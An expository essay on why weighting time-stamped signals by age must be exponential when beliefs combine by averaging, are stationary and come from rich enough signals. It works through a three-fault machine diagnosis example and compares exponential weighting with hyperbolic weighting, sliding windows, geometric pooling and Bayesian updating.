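# When timed signals must be weighted exponentially: stationarity, richness and discounting

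## What it means to weight signals by age

An agent often has to form a belief from information that arrived at different times. An election forecaster, for example, may have polls from the past several months. Weighting by age means that how much each item counts depends on how long ago it arrived. Exponential weighting, a very common version, multiplies an item's weight by the same number for every further unit of age. An item might, for instance, lose half its remaining weight each day.

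The usual reason for giving old information less weight is that the world may have changed since it arrived. In *Learning-Augmented Moment Estimation on Time-Decay Models*, Nagawanshi, Panthangi and colleagues (2026) give the example of entertainment platforms, where recent songs and films usually matter more than old ones. They also give a legal reason, which is that European privacy law requires companies to delete personal data once it is no longer needed. An AI agent's stored memories can also go out of date. A user's preference from six months ago may no longer hold, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason to let a memory's score decay exponentially.

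Polling averages are one example. In *How Our Polling Averages Work*, a polling site explains that a poll's weight decays exponentially as the poll ages. The site multiplies the result by the square root of the sample size (up to a cap), by a factor for the population polled, and by a factor for the pollster's record of accuracy. Each weight is therefore the product of a part that depends on age and a part that does not. Suppose two polls differ only in size and date. One surveyed 900 people today, and the other surveyed 1,600 people long enough ago to have lost half its weight. The first gets √900 = 30 and the second gets √1,600 × 0.5 = 20, so the newer poll counts for more although it is smaller. The site also halves the weight of both polls if a firm publishes two within three weeks. This penalty fits the split badly, because it makes a poll's weight depend on what else the firm has published.

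### A machine with three possible faults

Suppose a machine has broken down and exactly one of three faults is responsible. An engineer has a vibration reading (a), an oil test (b) and a remark from the operator (c). A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each fault, that add up to 1. The belief (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives fault 1 a probability of 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. A signal is a piece of information that, taken alone, leads the agent, here the engineer, to a definite belief. Its age is the time between receiving it and forming the belief. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, also measure time backwards from the present, in whole steps, with the present as 0. Here a step is one hour.

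Each signal also has an intrinsic weight, w(x), the part of its weight that does not depend on age. The engineer trusts the oil test twice as much as either of the others, so b has intrinsic weight 2 while a and c have 1. Each unit of age multiplies the weight by the discount factor, q. With q = 0.5, the full weights are as follows.

| Signal | Belief from the signal alone | Intrinsic weight | Age in hours | 0.5 to the power of age | Full weight | Share of the total |
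|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4/9 |
| b | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4/9 |
| c | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1/9 |

The last column comes from dividing each full weight by the sum of all three, 1.125. This step makes the shares add up to 1, and an average that uses such shares is a normalised average. If f(x) stands for the belief from signal x alone, the combined belief is

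$$\text{belief} = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,q^{\text{age}(x)}\,f(x)}{\sum_x w(x)\,q^{\text{age}(x)}}$$

For fault 1 this gives 4/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 0.1, or about 0.411. Doing the same sum for the other two faults gives a combined belief of about (0.411, 0.411, 0.178). Faults 1 and 2 tie because signal b starts with twice the weight of a but is an hour older, and at q = 0.5 a signal loses half its weight each hour.

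Changing the discount factor can send the engineer to a different part of the machine. With q = 1, age makes no difference, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the belief is (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), so fault 2 leads. Fault 2 leads for every q between 0.5 and 2. Below 0.5 the newest signal has the most weight and fault 1 leads, while above 2 the oldest signal has the most weight and fault 3 leads. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi allow any positive discount factor, including values above 1. Such a value could be useful if the vibration sensor and the oil sampler had been deteriorating all morning, since the engineer might then trust the earlier information more.

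The idea of forming a belief by averaging predates the version with ages. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, considered a physician who must give a prognosis from past cases. Under their conditions, the physician's belief is an average of the beliefs that the individual cases induce, with more weight on cases that resemble the present patient. Similarity plays the same role there as intrinsic weight does in the engineer's example.

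### Half-life

A discount factor of 0.97 per day is hard to picture. Most people find it easier to think in terms of the half-life, the age at which a signal has lost half its weight. If h is the half-life, then q to the power of h equals 1/2, and solving for h gives

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln q}$$

for any q between 0 and 1. A discount factor of 0.5 per hour means a half-life of one hour; 0.9 means about 6.6 hours, and 0.99 about 69. Going the other way, q is 0.5 to the power of 1/h. A half-life also survives a change of units, which a discount factor does not: 0.5 per hour is the same rule as 0.00000006 per day.

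Writers in different fields use different symbols for the same quantity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses an exponential with decay rate λ = −ln q. In pandas, a Python data-analysis library, the user can supply a half-life h, which the software converts into a smoothing factor α = 1 − exp(−ln 2 / h); q is then 1 − α. When time comes in whole steps, many authors call the same rule "geometric" rather than "exponential", as in MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing*, where past observations receive geometrically decreasing weights.

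### Other ways to weight by age

A normalised average does not require exponential weights. Any function that assigns a positive number to each age would work, and some weights can even be zero as long as at least one signal has a positive weight. The table compares four common functions and the belief each would produce in the three-fault example. Hyperbolic weighting uses the weight 1/(1+kt), where t is age and k sets how fast the weight falls; here k is 1. The sliding window gives full weight to signals up to two hours old and ignores the rest.

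| Weighting | Factor at age t | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 10 | Combined belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.275, 0.450, 0.275) |
| Exponential, q = 0.5 | 0.5 to the power of t | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 | (0.411, 0.411, 0.178) |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1+t) | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.091 | (0.347, 0.429, 0.224) |
| Sliding window | 1 up to t = 2, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.333, 0.567, 0.100) |

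The exponential and hyperbolic rows are equal at one hour, but by ten hours the hyperbolic factor is more than ninety times as large. An exponential weight loses the same proportion every hour, while a hyperbolic weight loses half in the first hour, a third of the remainder in the second, a quarter of the remainder in the third, and so on. The first three halvings of the hyperbolic weight therefore take 1, 2 and 4 hours, so it has no single half-life.

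Computer scientists who work on data streams, where items arrive too fast to store, treat these functions as alternatives. Nagawanshi and colleagues cover sliding windows, exponential decay and polynomial decay. Polynomial decay divides an item's weight by a power of its position, counted back from the newest. With the first power and the newest item at position 1, this is the hyperbolic row of the table. *Improved Algorithms for Time Decay Streams* (2019) repeats an earlier complaint that exponential weights and sliding windows often fall off too quickly for practical purposes, and suggests polynomial decay for jobs such as judging the reliability of network links. For example, under exponential weighting with a half-life of an hour, a failure ten hours ago counts twice as much as one eleven hours ago, though few engineers would care about the difference. Under the hyperbolic rule, it counts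 about 9 per cent more.

### How people choose a curve in practice

In applied work, people mostly choose the weighting curve for convenience or fit it to data. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, built a scoring rule for systems that fetch documents for a language model to use. The default half-life is 14 days, a loss of just under 5 per cent a day. Grofsky chose it as a reasonable compromise for corporate security data and expects other users to change it. The rule is very sensitive to its settings. On a large collection of login records, the newest relevant item never reached the top ten results under the default balance between recency and similarity, but always did after Grofsky tuned that balance to the collection.

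Grofsky's score also differs from the engineer's weight because it adds a recency term to a similarity term. Similarity counts for 70 per cent by default, so a perfectly matching document never scores below 0.7, however old it gets. Under a weight of the form w(x) times q to the power of age, with q below 1, any document's weight approaches zero as it ages. Although both rules contain an exponential, they can rank the same two documents in opposite orders.

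Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the American forecaster Nate Silver, goes further in using data to set the weights. It chooses how much its polling averages favor recent polls by testing which settings best predict new polls over the following two weeks. The settings differ from one question to another. For the question of which party voters want in Congress, they make the average respond more strongly to new polls as Election Day approaches, so a ten-day-old poll can lose a different share of its influence in March than in October.

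*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether information goes out of date exponentially. Karhade measured how long recorded facts last before a meaningfully different value replaces them. If a fact's weight should be the probability that it is still current, exponential weights are correct when the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a still-current fact gets replaced, is constant. In the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles, the hazard fell with age wherever facts changed at all. It also fell in nine of ten groups of facts in simulated patient records, although these records partly reflect the rules the simulator's designers wrote. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which follow fixed schedules.

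Karhade also ran a retrieval test on artificial data, in which using one exponential rate for every fact scored 0.015 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.274 for ignoring age altogether. The single rate was probably more to blame than the exponential shape, since a genetic test result stays good for a lifetime and a blood pressure reading for hours. Using separate decay curves for separate kinds of fact brought the score back to 0.241. Letting the curves also vary with the setting and the individual case raised it to 0.260, still slightly worse than ignoring age. These results make it hard to defend exponential weighting as a general description of how facts expire. A general argument for it, if there is one, has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the way an agent combines signals.

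### Past signals and future outcomes

Economists use the same arithmetic to weight future outcomes. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews research on intertemporal choice, which covers decisions that trade off costs and benefits at different times. The standard model, discounted utility, multiplies the value of each future outcome by q for every unit of delay and adds up the results. With q = 0.5 per hour, a plan that pays 1, 2 and 1 after one, two and three hours is worth 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.125 now.

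The same 1.125 appeared in the engineer's calculation, but only as a divisor. Doubling every intrinsic weight would have doubled it without changing the belief. For the person choosing a plan, 1.125 is the plan's value. The plan is better than an immediate payment of 1 and worse than an immediate payment of 1.2, and doubling its payments doubles its value.

The reasons for discounting also differ. People discount an old reading because it may no longer be true, and a future payment because they are impatient or doubt that it will arrive. So an argument that beliefs must weight the past exponentially does not immediately support exponential discounting of the future, and vice versa, even though the formulas look similar.

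### Stationarity and the question of uniqueness

Beliefs are stationary if adding the same amount to every signal's age leaves them unchanged. If an engineer has signals a, b and c that are 1, 2 and 3 hours old, and waits an hour before thinking about them, she must reach the same belief as she would have without waiting, even though the signals are now 2, 3 and 4 hours old. In statistics, stationarity is instead a property of a random process, which is stationary if shifting it in time leaves all its probabilities the same. The noise from a well-maintained machine might be an example. Neither property implies the other. The engineer's beliefs can be stationary even if the machine's noise gets steadily worse, and can fail to be stationary even if the noise never changes. Economists also apply the word to preferences, in a third sense.

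An arbitrary weighting rule needs a separate weight for every age, and in principle a separate list of weights for every signal. Exponential weighting replaces them all with one number, q. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi proved that exponential weighting is the only possibility when beliefs are stationary, beliefs combine by averaging, and the signals are varied enough. Most of the restriction comes from the averaging condition, which severely limits the weights even before time is considered.

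## How averaging fixes the weight of each signal

Suppose the engineer's signals all arrive at the same moment, so their age doesn't matter. She can form a belief from different sets of them, such as the vibration reading (a) alone, the reading and the oil test (b), or those two and the operator's remark (c). Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi represent these beliefs by a function f, where f(A) is her belief given the set of signals A. Nothing so far requires her to use weights, and she could form each belief in a different way.

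Strict weighted averaging connects the beliefs from different sets. For any two sets A and B with no signal in common, it requires that

$$f(A\cup B)=\lambda f(A)+(1-\lambda)f(B)\quad\text{for some }\lambda\text{ strictly between 0 and 1}$$

The belief from the combined set therefore lies on the straight line between the two separate beliefs, but not at either end. The condition looks weak because λ can differ for every pair of sets. Under the formula alone, the engineer could give the vibration reading a third of the influence when she combines it with the oil test and nine tenths with the operator's remark.

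Her signals must also be varied enough, a condition called richness. The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so she can plot any belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each fault. Richness requires that the beliefs her signals produce do not all lie on one line in this triangle. Her signals meet this condition because the beliefs from a, b and c are the corners of a smaller triangle.

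Given richness, strict weighted averaging holds if and only if every signal x has a positive weight w(x) and the belief from any set is the normalised average with these weights (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, Theorem 1). This is the earlier formula for the combined belief with q equal to 1. Each signal has the same weight in every set. The weights are unique up to scale, so the engineer may double all of them but may not change one relative to another. Given the beliefs from ten single signals, she fixes the beliefs from all 1,013 sets of two or more by choosing the weights of nine signals relative to the tenth. The theorem does not specify how a weight should change with age.

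### Why the weights cannot vary from set to set

The proof mostly consists of finding where lines cross. Suppose that when the engineer has only the vibration reading and the oil test, she gives the oil test twice the influence of the vibration reading. Her belief is then (0.333, 0.567, 0.1). Suppose also that when she has only the oil test (b) and the operator's remark (c), she gives the oil test twice the influence of the remark. Her belief is then (0.1, 0.567, 0.333).

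Now she considers all three signals. If she groups them as {a, b} and {c}, her belief must lie on the line from (0.333, 0.567, 0.1) to her belief from c alone. If she groups them as {b, c} and {a}, it must lie on the line from (0.1, 0.567, 0.333) to her belief from a alone. The two lines cross only at (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), so this must be her belief.

She can also group the signals as {a, c} and {b}. The line from the belief from b through the crossing point meets the line between the beliefs from a and c halfway, at (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). She therefore has to give the vibration reading and the operator's remark equal influence, although she has never compared them. If she gave the vibration reading three times the influence of the remark, her belief from a and c would be (0.625, 0.1, 0.275). The three lines would then not meet at one point, and no belief from all three signals would satisfy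 the averaging condition. This follows from Ceva's theorem, which says that lines from the corners of a triangle to the opposite sides meet at one point only if the ratios in which they divide the sides multiply to 1.

The general proof begins with the ratio between two weights. Since the belief from a, b and c lies on the line between f({a, b}) and f({c}), adding c shrinks the shares of a and b in the same proportion. In the example, they go from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/4 and 1/2. Their ratio stays the same, as it would if the engineer added another signal instead of c. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi can therefore give one signal a weight of 1, work out the other weights from pairs, and extend the formula to larger sets one signal at a time. At each size, separating one signal from the rest gives a line that contains the belief, separating a different signal gives a second line, and the belief is where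 the two lines cross.

This fails if all the beliefs in a set lie on one line. Suppose a maintenance log (d) leads the engineer to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), halfway between the beliefs from a and b. Every way of splitting {a, b, d} gives the same line, so averaging shows only that her belief lies somewhere on it. The proof therefore adds c, whose belief lies off the line. Sets that include c give crossing lines, which fix the belief from all four signals. The belief from a, b and d must then also lie on the line through f({c}) and f({a, b, c, d}), which meets the original line at only one point.

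This argument works even if the engineer never receives the operator's remark, as long as she knows what she would believe if she did. The theorem is about the beliefs she would form from every possible set of signals, so observing only one of her beliefs would not show whether she satisfied the averaging condition.

### When all the beliefs lie on one line

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show in their Example 3 that the theorem fails without richness. The example has three signals, x, y and z, and each belief is a single number, which can be read as the probability of fault 1 when only two faults are possible.

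| Signals | Belief | Ratio of weights it implies |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | |
| y | 1/2 | |
| z | 1 | |
| x and y | 1/4 | w(x)/w(y) = 1 |
| y and z | 3/4 | w(y)/w(z) = 1 |
| x and z | 3/8 | w(x)/w(z) = 5/3 |
| x, y and z | 7/16 | |

These beliefs satisfy strict weighted averaging. For every way of splitting the three signals into two groups, the belief from all three, 7/16, lies between the beliefs from the two groups: between 1/4 and 1, between 3/4 and 0, and between 3/8 and 1/2. But no weights could produce these beliefs. If x and y have equal weights, and y and z have equal weights, then x and z must as well, and the belief from x and z would be 1/2. Their actual belief, 3/8, requires x to have 5/3 the weight of z. If there were a fourth signal with a belief off the line, the agent could not hold these beliefs without violating the averaging condition.

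Richness cannot hold when there are only two possible states, because every belief then has the form (p, 1 − p) and all such beliefs lie on one line. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, a forecaster can therefore combine signals by averaging and still vary their relative weights from set to set. Billot and colleagues exclude two-state problems for this reason, and refer to separate work by Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler that derives fixed weights for the two-state case from other axioms.

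Three states are not always enough either. If every signal helps the engineer tell fault 1 from fault 2 but leaves the probability of fault 3 at 10 per cent, her beliefs still lie on a line.

### Signals that overrule others

Strict weighted averaging requires every signal to have some influence. Suppose the engineer also has photographs from inside the casing, and ignores the vibration reading whenever she has a photograph. Her belief from both is then the same as her belief from the photograph alone, which is at one end of the line.

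The weaker condition, which Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call weighted averaging, permits this by letting λ equal 0 or 1. Their theorem for this condition requires a stronger form of richness. Each signal must have at least two partners with which it mixes, meaning that the belief from the pair differs from the belief from either member alone. The three single-signal beliefs must not lie on one line. A lone photograph that overruled everything else would fail this test, but three photographs that pointed to different faults could pass it.

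Under these conditions, Theorem 2 gives each signal a rank as well as a weight. The agent takes the weighted average of the highest-ranked signals in the set and ignores the rest. Strict weighted averaging is the case where all signals have the same rank. Weights cannot be compared across ranks, since the engineer could multiply the weight of every photograph by a thousand without changing any belief.

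Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that there can be only one rank if the possible signals include every mixture of any two of them and a small change in a signal always makes a small change in belief. With more than one rank, the engineer could move gradually from a low-ranked signal to a high-ranked one, and at some point her belief would jump.

### Repeated cases

Billot and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem for the physician who learns from past cases, and Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi adapted their proof. The physician's database is a list in which the same case can appear several times. Under the invariance axiom, the order of the list makes no difference to the physician's belief. Recent cases can still count for more, because a case's description can include its date. Under the concatenation axiom, joining two lists gives a belief strictly between the beliefs from each.

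If the beliefs do not all lie on one line, then every case has a fixed positive weight, and the physician counts it once for each time it appears. Suppose all the weights are equal and each case makes her certain of the outcome it had. Three recoveries and one relapse then give a 75 per cent chance of recovery, which is the ordinary relative frequency, and entering the whole database twice does not change it.

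Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi work with sets, which can contain only one copy of each signal, and require averaging only for sets that do not overlap. They would have to treat three identical patients as three separate signals, which could have different weights.

The proof by Billot and colleagues has a gap. To compare the weights of two cases, it uses a third case whose belief does not lie on a line with theirs. If the two cases lead to the same belief, no such third case exists, because the three beliefs are then at most two distinct points, which always lie on a line. This would happen often in practice, since any two patients who recovered might lead the physician to the same belief. Wang (2019), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies: A Comment*, strengthened the theorem to cover this situation. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi handle it by comparing each signal to one that leads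 to a different belief.

### Averaging as Bayesian updating

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also prove that, for a finite number of signals and a rich set of beliefs, an agent satisfies strict weighted averaging if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule. Whether this shows that averaging is rational depends on what it means to receive a set of signals.

In their result the signals are disjoint events, so only one of them can happen. Suppose that exactly one of three warning lights comes on whenever the machine fails: light b in half of all failures, and lights a and c in a quarter each. On their own, the lights would lead the engineer to the same beliefs as her three signals did. The operator remembers that the light was a or b but not which. Bayes' rule gives fault 1 a probability of

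$$\frac{0.25\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.1}{0.25+0.5}\approx 0.333$$

and the whole belief is (0.333, 0.567, 0.1). This is the average with weights 1 and 2, where a light's weight is proportional to how often it comes on. The weaker averaging condition has a similar interpretation, in which a lower-ranked signal has probability zero as long as a higher-ranked one is possible.

The set {a, b} here means that a *or* b happened, so adding signals to the set makes her less informed. If the operator tells her that the light was a, b or c, she learns nothing and keeps the belief she held before the failure. An engineer with both a vibration reading and an oil test knows instead that a *and* b happened. To update on both by Bayes' rule, she would need to know how probable the two results are together, and neither the weights nor the single-signal beliefs tell her that. The equivalence is sound, but it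 does not justify averaging pieces of evidence that the agent has at the same time.

Richness matters here too. Shmaya and Yariv found an example with two states in which an agent satisfies the averaging condition but cannot be a Bayesian. They later proved a more permissive result. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) summarises it as saying that a prior and the beliefs that might replace it are consistent with Bayes' rule if the prior lies strictly inside the region those beliefs span. For the warning lights, any prior inside the small triangle would be consistent with Bayes' rule, given suitable frequencies for the lights. The engineer's beliefs from pairs of lights then narrow the possible priors to one.

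### Preferences that both sets support

Another defence of averaging starts from decisions. Suppose the engineer would consider repairing the machine at least as good as replacing it if she had only the signals in A, and also if she had only those in B. It seems reasonable that she should still do so when she has both sets. If she would strictly prefer repair given at least one of the sets alone, she should strictly prefer it given both. This condition resembles the Pareto principle in economics, under which a group should prefer one option to another if all its members do.

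Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that this condition is equivalent to strict weighted averaging. When an agent maximises expected value, the beliefs at which she prefers repair are those on one side of a straight line through the triangle. If f(A) and f(B) are both on that side, so is every belief between them. If f(A ∪ B) were not between them, some line would have f(A) and f(B) on one side and f(A ∪ B) on the other, and the agent would break the condition in the choice corresponding to that line.

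Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, apply the same idea to experts. Each expert has a prior, which ranks decision rules by their average loss, and the combined prior must keep any ranking that two separate groups of experts share. Weaker versions of the condition imply less. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) cites a restricted Pareto condition under which a society's belief combines its members' beliefs with weights that add up to 1, but its own proof does not rule out negative weights.

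Noor and Yang defend a similar principle more forcefully. Their agent sees a signal but does not know which of two sources produced it. If she would prefer option f to option g whichever source she learned it was, she should prefer f before she learns. Otherwise a bookmaker could charge her a small fee to swap f for g, reveal the source, and let her swap back, leaving her with f again but poorer by the fee.

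The argument works because she will learn which source it was, and it again applies to one source or the other. An engineer who already has both test results has nothing left to learn about which one she has, so the bookmaker has no second step.

### Two signals that each give 0.8

Averaging appears badly wrong for some kinds of evidence. Suppose two faults are initially equally likely, and a test result raises the probability of fault 1 to 0.8. That result must be four times as probable under fault 1 as under fault 2. If a second test with independent errors gives a result of the same strength, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the probability of fault 1 is 16/17, or about 0.94. Any weighted average of the two probabilities is still 0.8, and it would remain 0.8 after ten such results, even though the odds would then be more than a million to one.

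This example has only two states, so Theorem 1 does not apply, but adding a third fault makes no real difference. The table shows what the engineer would believe about three faults if she had two independent signals and initially thought all the faults equally likely. Geometric pooling, a third method, raises each belief to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product. The weights add up to 1, and the two signals have equal weight in both pooling rows.

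| Method | Both signals give (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | One gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the other (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.800, 0.100, 0.100) | (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) |
| Geometric pooling | (0.800, 0.100, 0.100) | (0.425, 0.425, 0.150) |
| Multiplying likelihoods | (0.970, 0.015, 0.015) | (0.471, 0.471, 0.059) |

The last column is also a counterexample to the argument from shared preferences. Suppose inspecting the machine for fault 3 is worthwhile only if the fault's probability is above 8 per cent. With either signal alone the probability is 10 per cent, so the engineer would inspect. With both it is 5.9 per cent, so she should not. Each signal is evidence against fault 3, but only the two together are strong enough to change her decision. A rule that kept every preference she would have under each signal alone would make her inspect when it isn't worthwhile.

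*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) uses "synergy" for cases where the opinions of several people support each other, so that the result is more extreme than any of them. Linear averaging rules this out. The rules that Easwaran and colleagues propose for learning from one's peers allow it, and the researchers count its absence as a fault in other rules. That criticism seems right when the peers have separate evidence, but it would be a mistake if they had all read the same test report, because the second opinion would then add nothing to the first.

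### When to average and when to multiply

The right method depends on how the signals relate to each other and on what the belief is about. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to get closer to the truth. They think the other two methods can be justified as ways to get closer to the truth, and that the choice between them depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information. Elsewhere, Dietrich objects to using the classic pooling rules, including averaging, to combine information that different people hold. *Support for Geometric Pooling* finds that geometric pooling is more compatible with Bayesian updating than averaging is, even without assuming that everyone starts from the same prior.

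These criticisms are about combining opinions, and averaging does better when each signal is a sample of the quantity being estimated. If 80 per cent of patients recovered in each of two hospitals, a new patient's chance of recovery is about 80 per cent, and multiplying the odds would wrongly give 94 per cent. The physician's cases likewise show how often patients like this one recover, rather than giving separate clues to a hidden fact about this patient.

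The same data can require averaging for one question and not for another. Suppose two polls of 900 people each find that 52 per cent support a candidate. The natural estimate of the candidate's support is the average, 52 per cent. But if the pollster had no strong view beforehand, the probability that a majority supports the candidate is about 88 per cent after either poll alone and 96 per cent after both. Averaging the two separate probabilities would give only 88 per cent.

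Billot and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, in which someone estimates the bias of a coin and then predicts several tosses. Suppose that one record of 1,000 tosses has 900 heads and another record of the same coin has 100. Either record alone gives a probability of about 0.18 that the next two tosses will be one head and one tail, so every average of the two also gives 0.18. The combined record has 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, which gives a probability of about 0.5. For a single toss, averaging 0.9 and 0.1 would have given the correct answer.

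Billot and colleagues also expect the axiom to fail when the agent learns from the data which cases are similar. A physician might discover, after adding a thousand new cases, that age predicts the outcome and blood type does not. An earlier case that matches the current patient's blood type but not their age should then lose weight relative to others, so its weight depends on what else is in the database. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) studied agents who learn similarity this way and found that, with many variables and few observations, the best measure of similarity is usually not unique and is computationally hard to find. Two physicians with the same records could therefore end up with different weights.

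The engineer should multiply the likelihoods of independent clues to one hidden fact, such as which part of a machine has failed, but she can still give some clues less weight. *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (Zinn, 2018) analyses weighted updating, in which the weight is an exponent on the likelihood. An exponent below 1 means that the agent treats the observation as less informative than Bayes' rule would. If one of the two signals that each gave 0.8 had an exponent of 0.5, its odds of 4 to 1 would shrink to 2 to 1, and the combined odds would be 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. Statisticians already use this method on data from older studies. Zinn cites the "power priors" of Ibrahim and Chen, which give data from previous studies an exponent between 0 and 1 and current data an exponent of 1.

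## How invariance to a time shift forces exponential weights

Once the engineer's signals arrive at different times, her belief depends on how old each signal is as well as on which signals she has. Strict weighted averaging still applies, and every signal keeps its age when she puts two sets together. Stationarity adds that if A is a set of signals and T lists their ages, then for any whole number of hours c,

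$$f(A,\,T+c)=f(A,\,T)$$

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove in their Proposition 1 that an agent who satisfies strict weighted averaging, stationarity and richness must have a positive intrinsic weight w(x) for each signal and a single positive discount factor q, such that

$$f(A,T)=\frac{\sum_{x\in A} q^{T(x)}\,w(x)\,f(x)}{\sum_{x\in A} q^{T(x)}\,w(x)}$$

for every set of signals and every choice of whole-number ages. The discount factor is unique, and the intrinsic weights are unique up to scale. It is easy to check that this formula is stationary: adding c to every age multiplies the top and the bottom by q to the power of c, which cancels. The harder part is showing that no other formula works.

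Averaging alone does not get there, because Theorem 1 would let the engineer choose a fresh set of weights whenever the ages changed.

### The proof

When two signals x and y lead to different beliefs, the belief from the pair is a point on the line between them, and its position shows the ratio of x's share to y's. Let R(x, s; y, t) be this ratio when x has age s and y has age t. By stationarity, adding the same amount to both ages leaves R unchanged. The ratios also multiply. If the beliefs from x, y and z do not lie on one line, then

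$$R(x,r;\,z,t)=R(x,r;\,y,s)\times R(y,s;\,z,t)$$

because at any fixed ages each signal has a single weight, and y's weight cancels.

Suppose first that all the signals have the same age. Theorem 1 then gives the intrinsic weights, and R(x, t; y, t) = w(x)/w(y). Stationarity makes these weights the same whether the signals are all one hour old or all fifty hours old.

Next, let x be one step older than y, and define q for this pair by writing the ratio of x to y as q times w(x)/w(y). Every pair has the same q, because q doesn't change when either signal is replaced by another of the same age. Suppose z replaces y. The ratio of x to z is the ratio of x to y multiplied by w(y)/w(z), so it equals q times w(x)/w(z). The same argument works for replacing x. If z lies on the line through x and y, the engineer can first switch to a signal off the line and then to z. Richness guarantees that such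 a signal exists.

Now let x be k steps older than y, and choose a go-between z that is one step younger than x. The ratio of x to z contributes one factor of q. The ratio of z to y, which are k − 1 steps apart, contributes q to the power of k − 1 if the formula already holds for shorter gaps. Multiplying them gives

$$R(x,t+k;\,y,t)=q^{k}\,\frac{w(x)}{w(y)}$$

so the formula holds for every gap. Two signals that lead to the same belief can be compared through a third. With the ratios of all the weights settled, Theorem 1 gives the belief from any larger set.

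The engineer's example shows how much this determines. The vibration reading (a), the oil test (b) and the operator's remark (c) are again one, two and three hours old. Suppose she gives a and b equal influence. Since b has twice the intrinsic weight of a, one hour must halve a signal's weight, so q is 0.5. The oil test must then have four times the influence of the remark, twice for its intrinsic weight and twice for the hour between them. The reading therefore also has four times the influence of the remark, without her having to judge separately how much a two-hour gap matters. Her belief from the reading and the remark alone is (0.66, 0.1, 0.24).

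The last induction in the printed proof contains two slips. In proving the formula for a signal of age k, it assigns ages k + 1 and k instead of k and k − 1. It also starts above age 3, although the earlier steps cover only age 2. Neither slip affects the result.

### Why two signals are not enough

Suppose the engineer could receive only the vibration reading and the oil test. A pair can be split in only one way, so averaging requires only that her belief from both signals lie between her beliefs from each alone. Stationarity requires only that its position between them depend on the signals' ages through the gap between those ages. The relative weight of the two signals can therefore be any positive function of the gap, including a hyperbolic one. For example, she could multiply the older signal's intrinsic weight by 1/(1 + gap). An oil test one hour older than the reading would then count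 for 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as the reading, and one nine hours older would count for 0.2.

Adding the operator's remark removes this freedom. With the signals one hour apart, the gap rule gives the reading and the oil test equal influence, and gives the oil test four times the influence of the remark. The reading should therefore have four times the influence of the remark, but the rule's factor of 1/3 for a two-hour gap gives it only three times. As a result, the lines that should cross at the belief from all three signals no longer meet at one point. If D(g) is the factor for a gap of g hours, the rule is consistent only if D(g + h) = D(g) × D(h) for all gaps g and h. For whole hours, this means that D(g) = D(1)^g.

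The argument requires the third signal to lead to a belief off the line through the other two. A forecaster with a yes-or-no question can have three signals and still use the hyperbolic gap rule. Suppose the signals give probabilities of rain of 0, 1/2 and 1, have equal intrinsic weights, and are one, two and three hours old, respectively. The gap rule gives 1/6 for the newest pair, 2/3 for the oldest pair and 1/4 for the two extremes. Averaging then allows any belief from all three signals between 1/4 and 1/2. Whatever the ages, averaging allows some beliefs close to 1/2, so the forecaster can satisfy both averaging and stationarity without exponential weights.

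### Ten hours without news

The more familiar hyperbolic rule weights each signal by 1/(1+t), where t is the signal's own age. It satisfies averaging because each signal has a definite weight at each age, but it is not stationary. The table shows what happens if the engineer receives her signals and then waits.

| Hours waited | Ages of a, b and c | Shares of a, b and c | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
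| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.35, 0.47, 0.18 | (0.347, 0.429, 0.224) |
| 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.23 | (0.289, 0.449, 0.262) |
| 100 | 101, 102, 103 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | (0.277, 0.450, 0.273) |

At first the remark's time factor is half that of the reading. Ten hours later it is six sevenths, since 13 hours is not much longer than 11. If the engineer's policy is to open the gearbox when fault 3 has a probability above 25 per cent, she leaves it closed at first and opens it ten hours later, although she has received no new information. The fault she thinks most likely can also change. If the oil test had an intrinsic weight of 1.5, and the signals were zero, one and two hours old, she would at first suspect fault 1 most, and two hours later fault 2.

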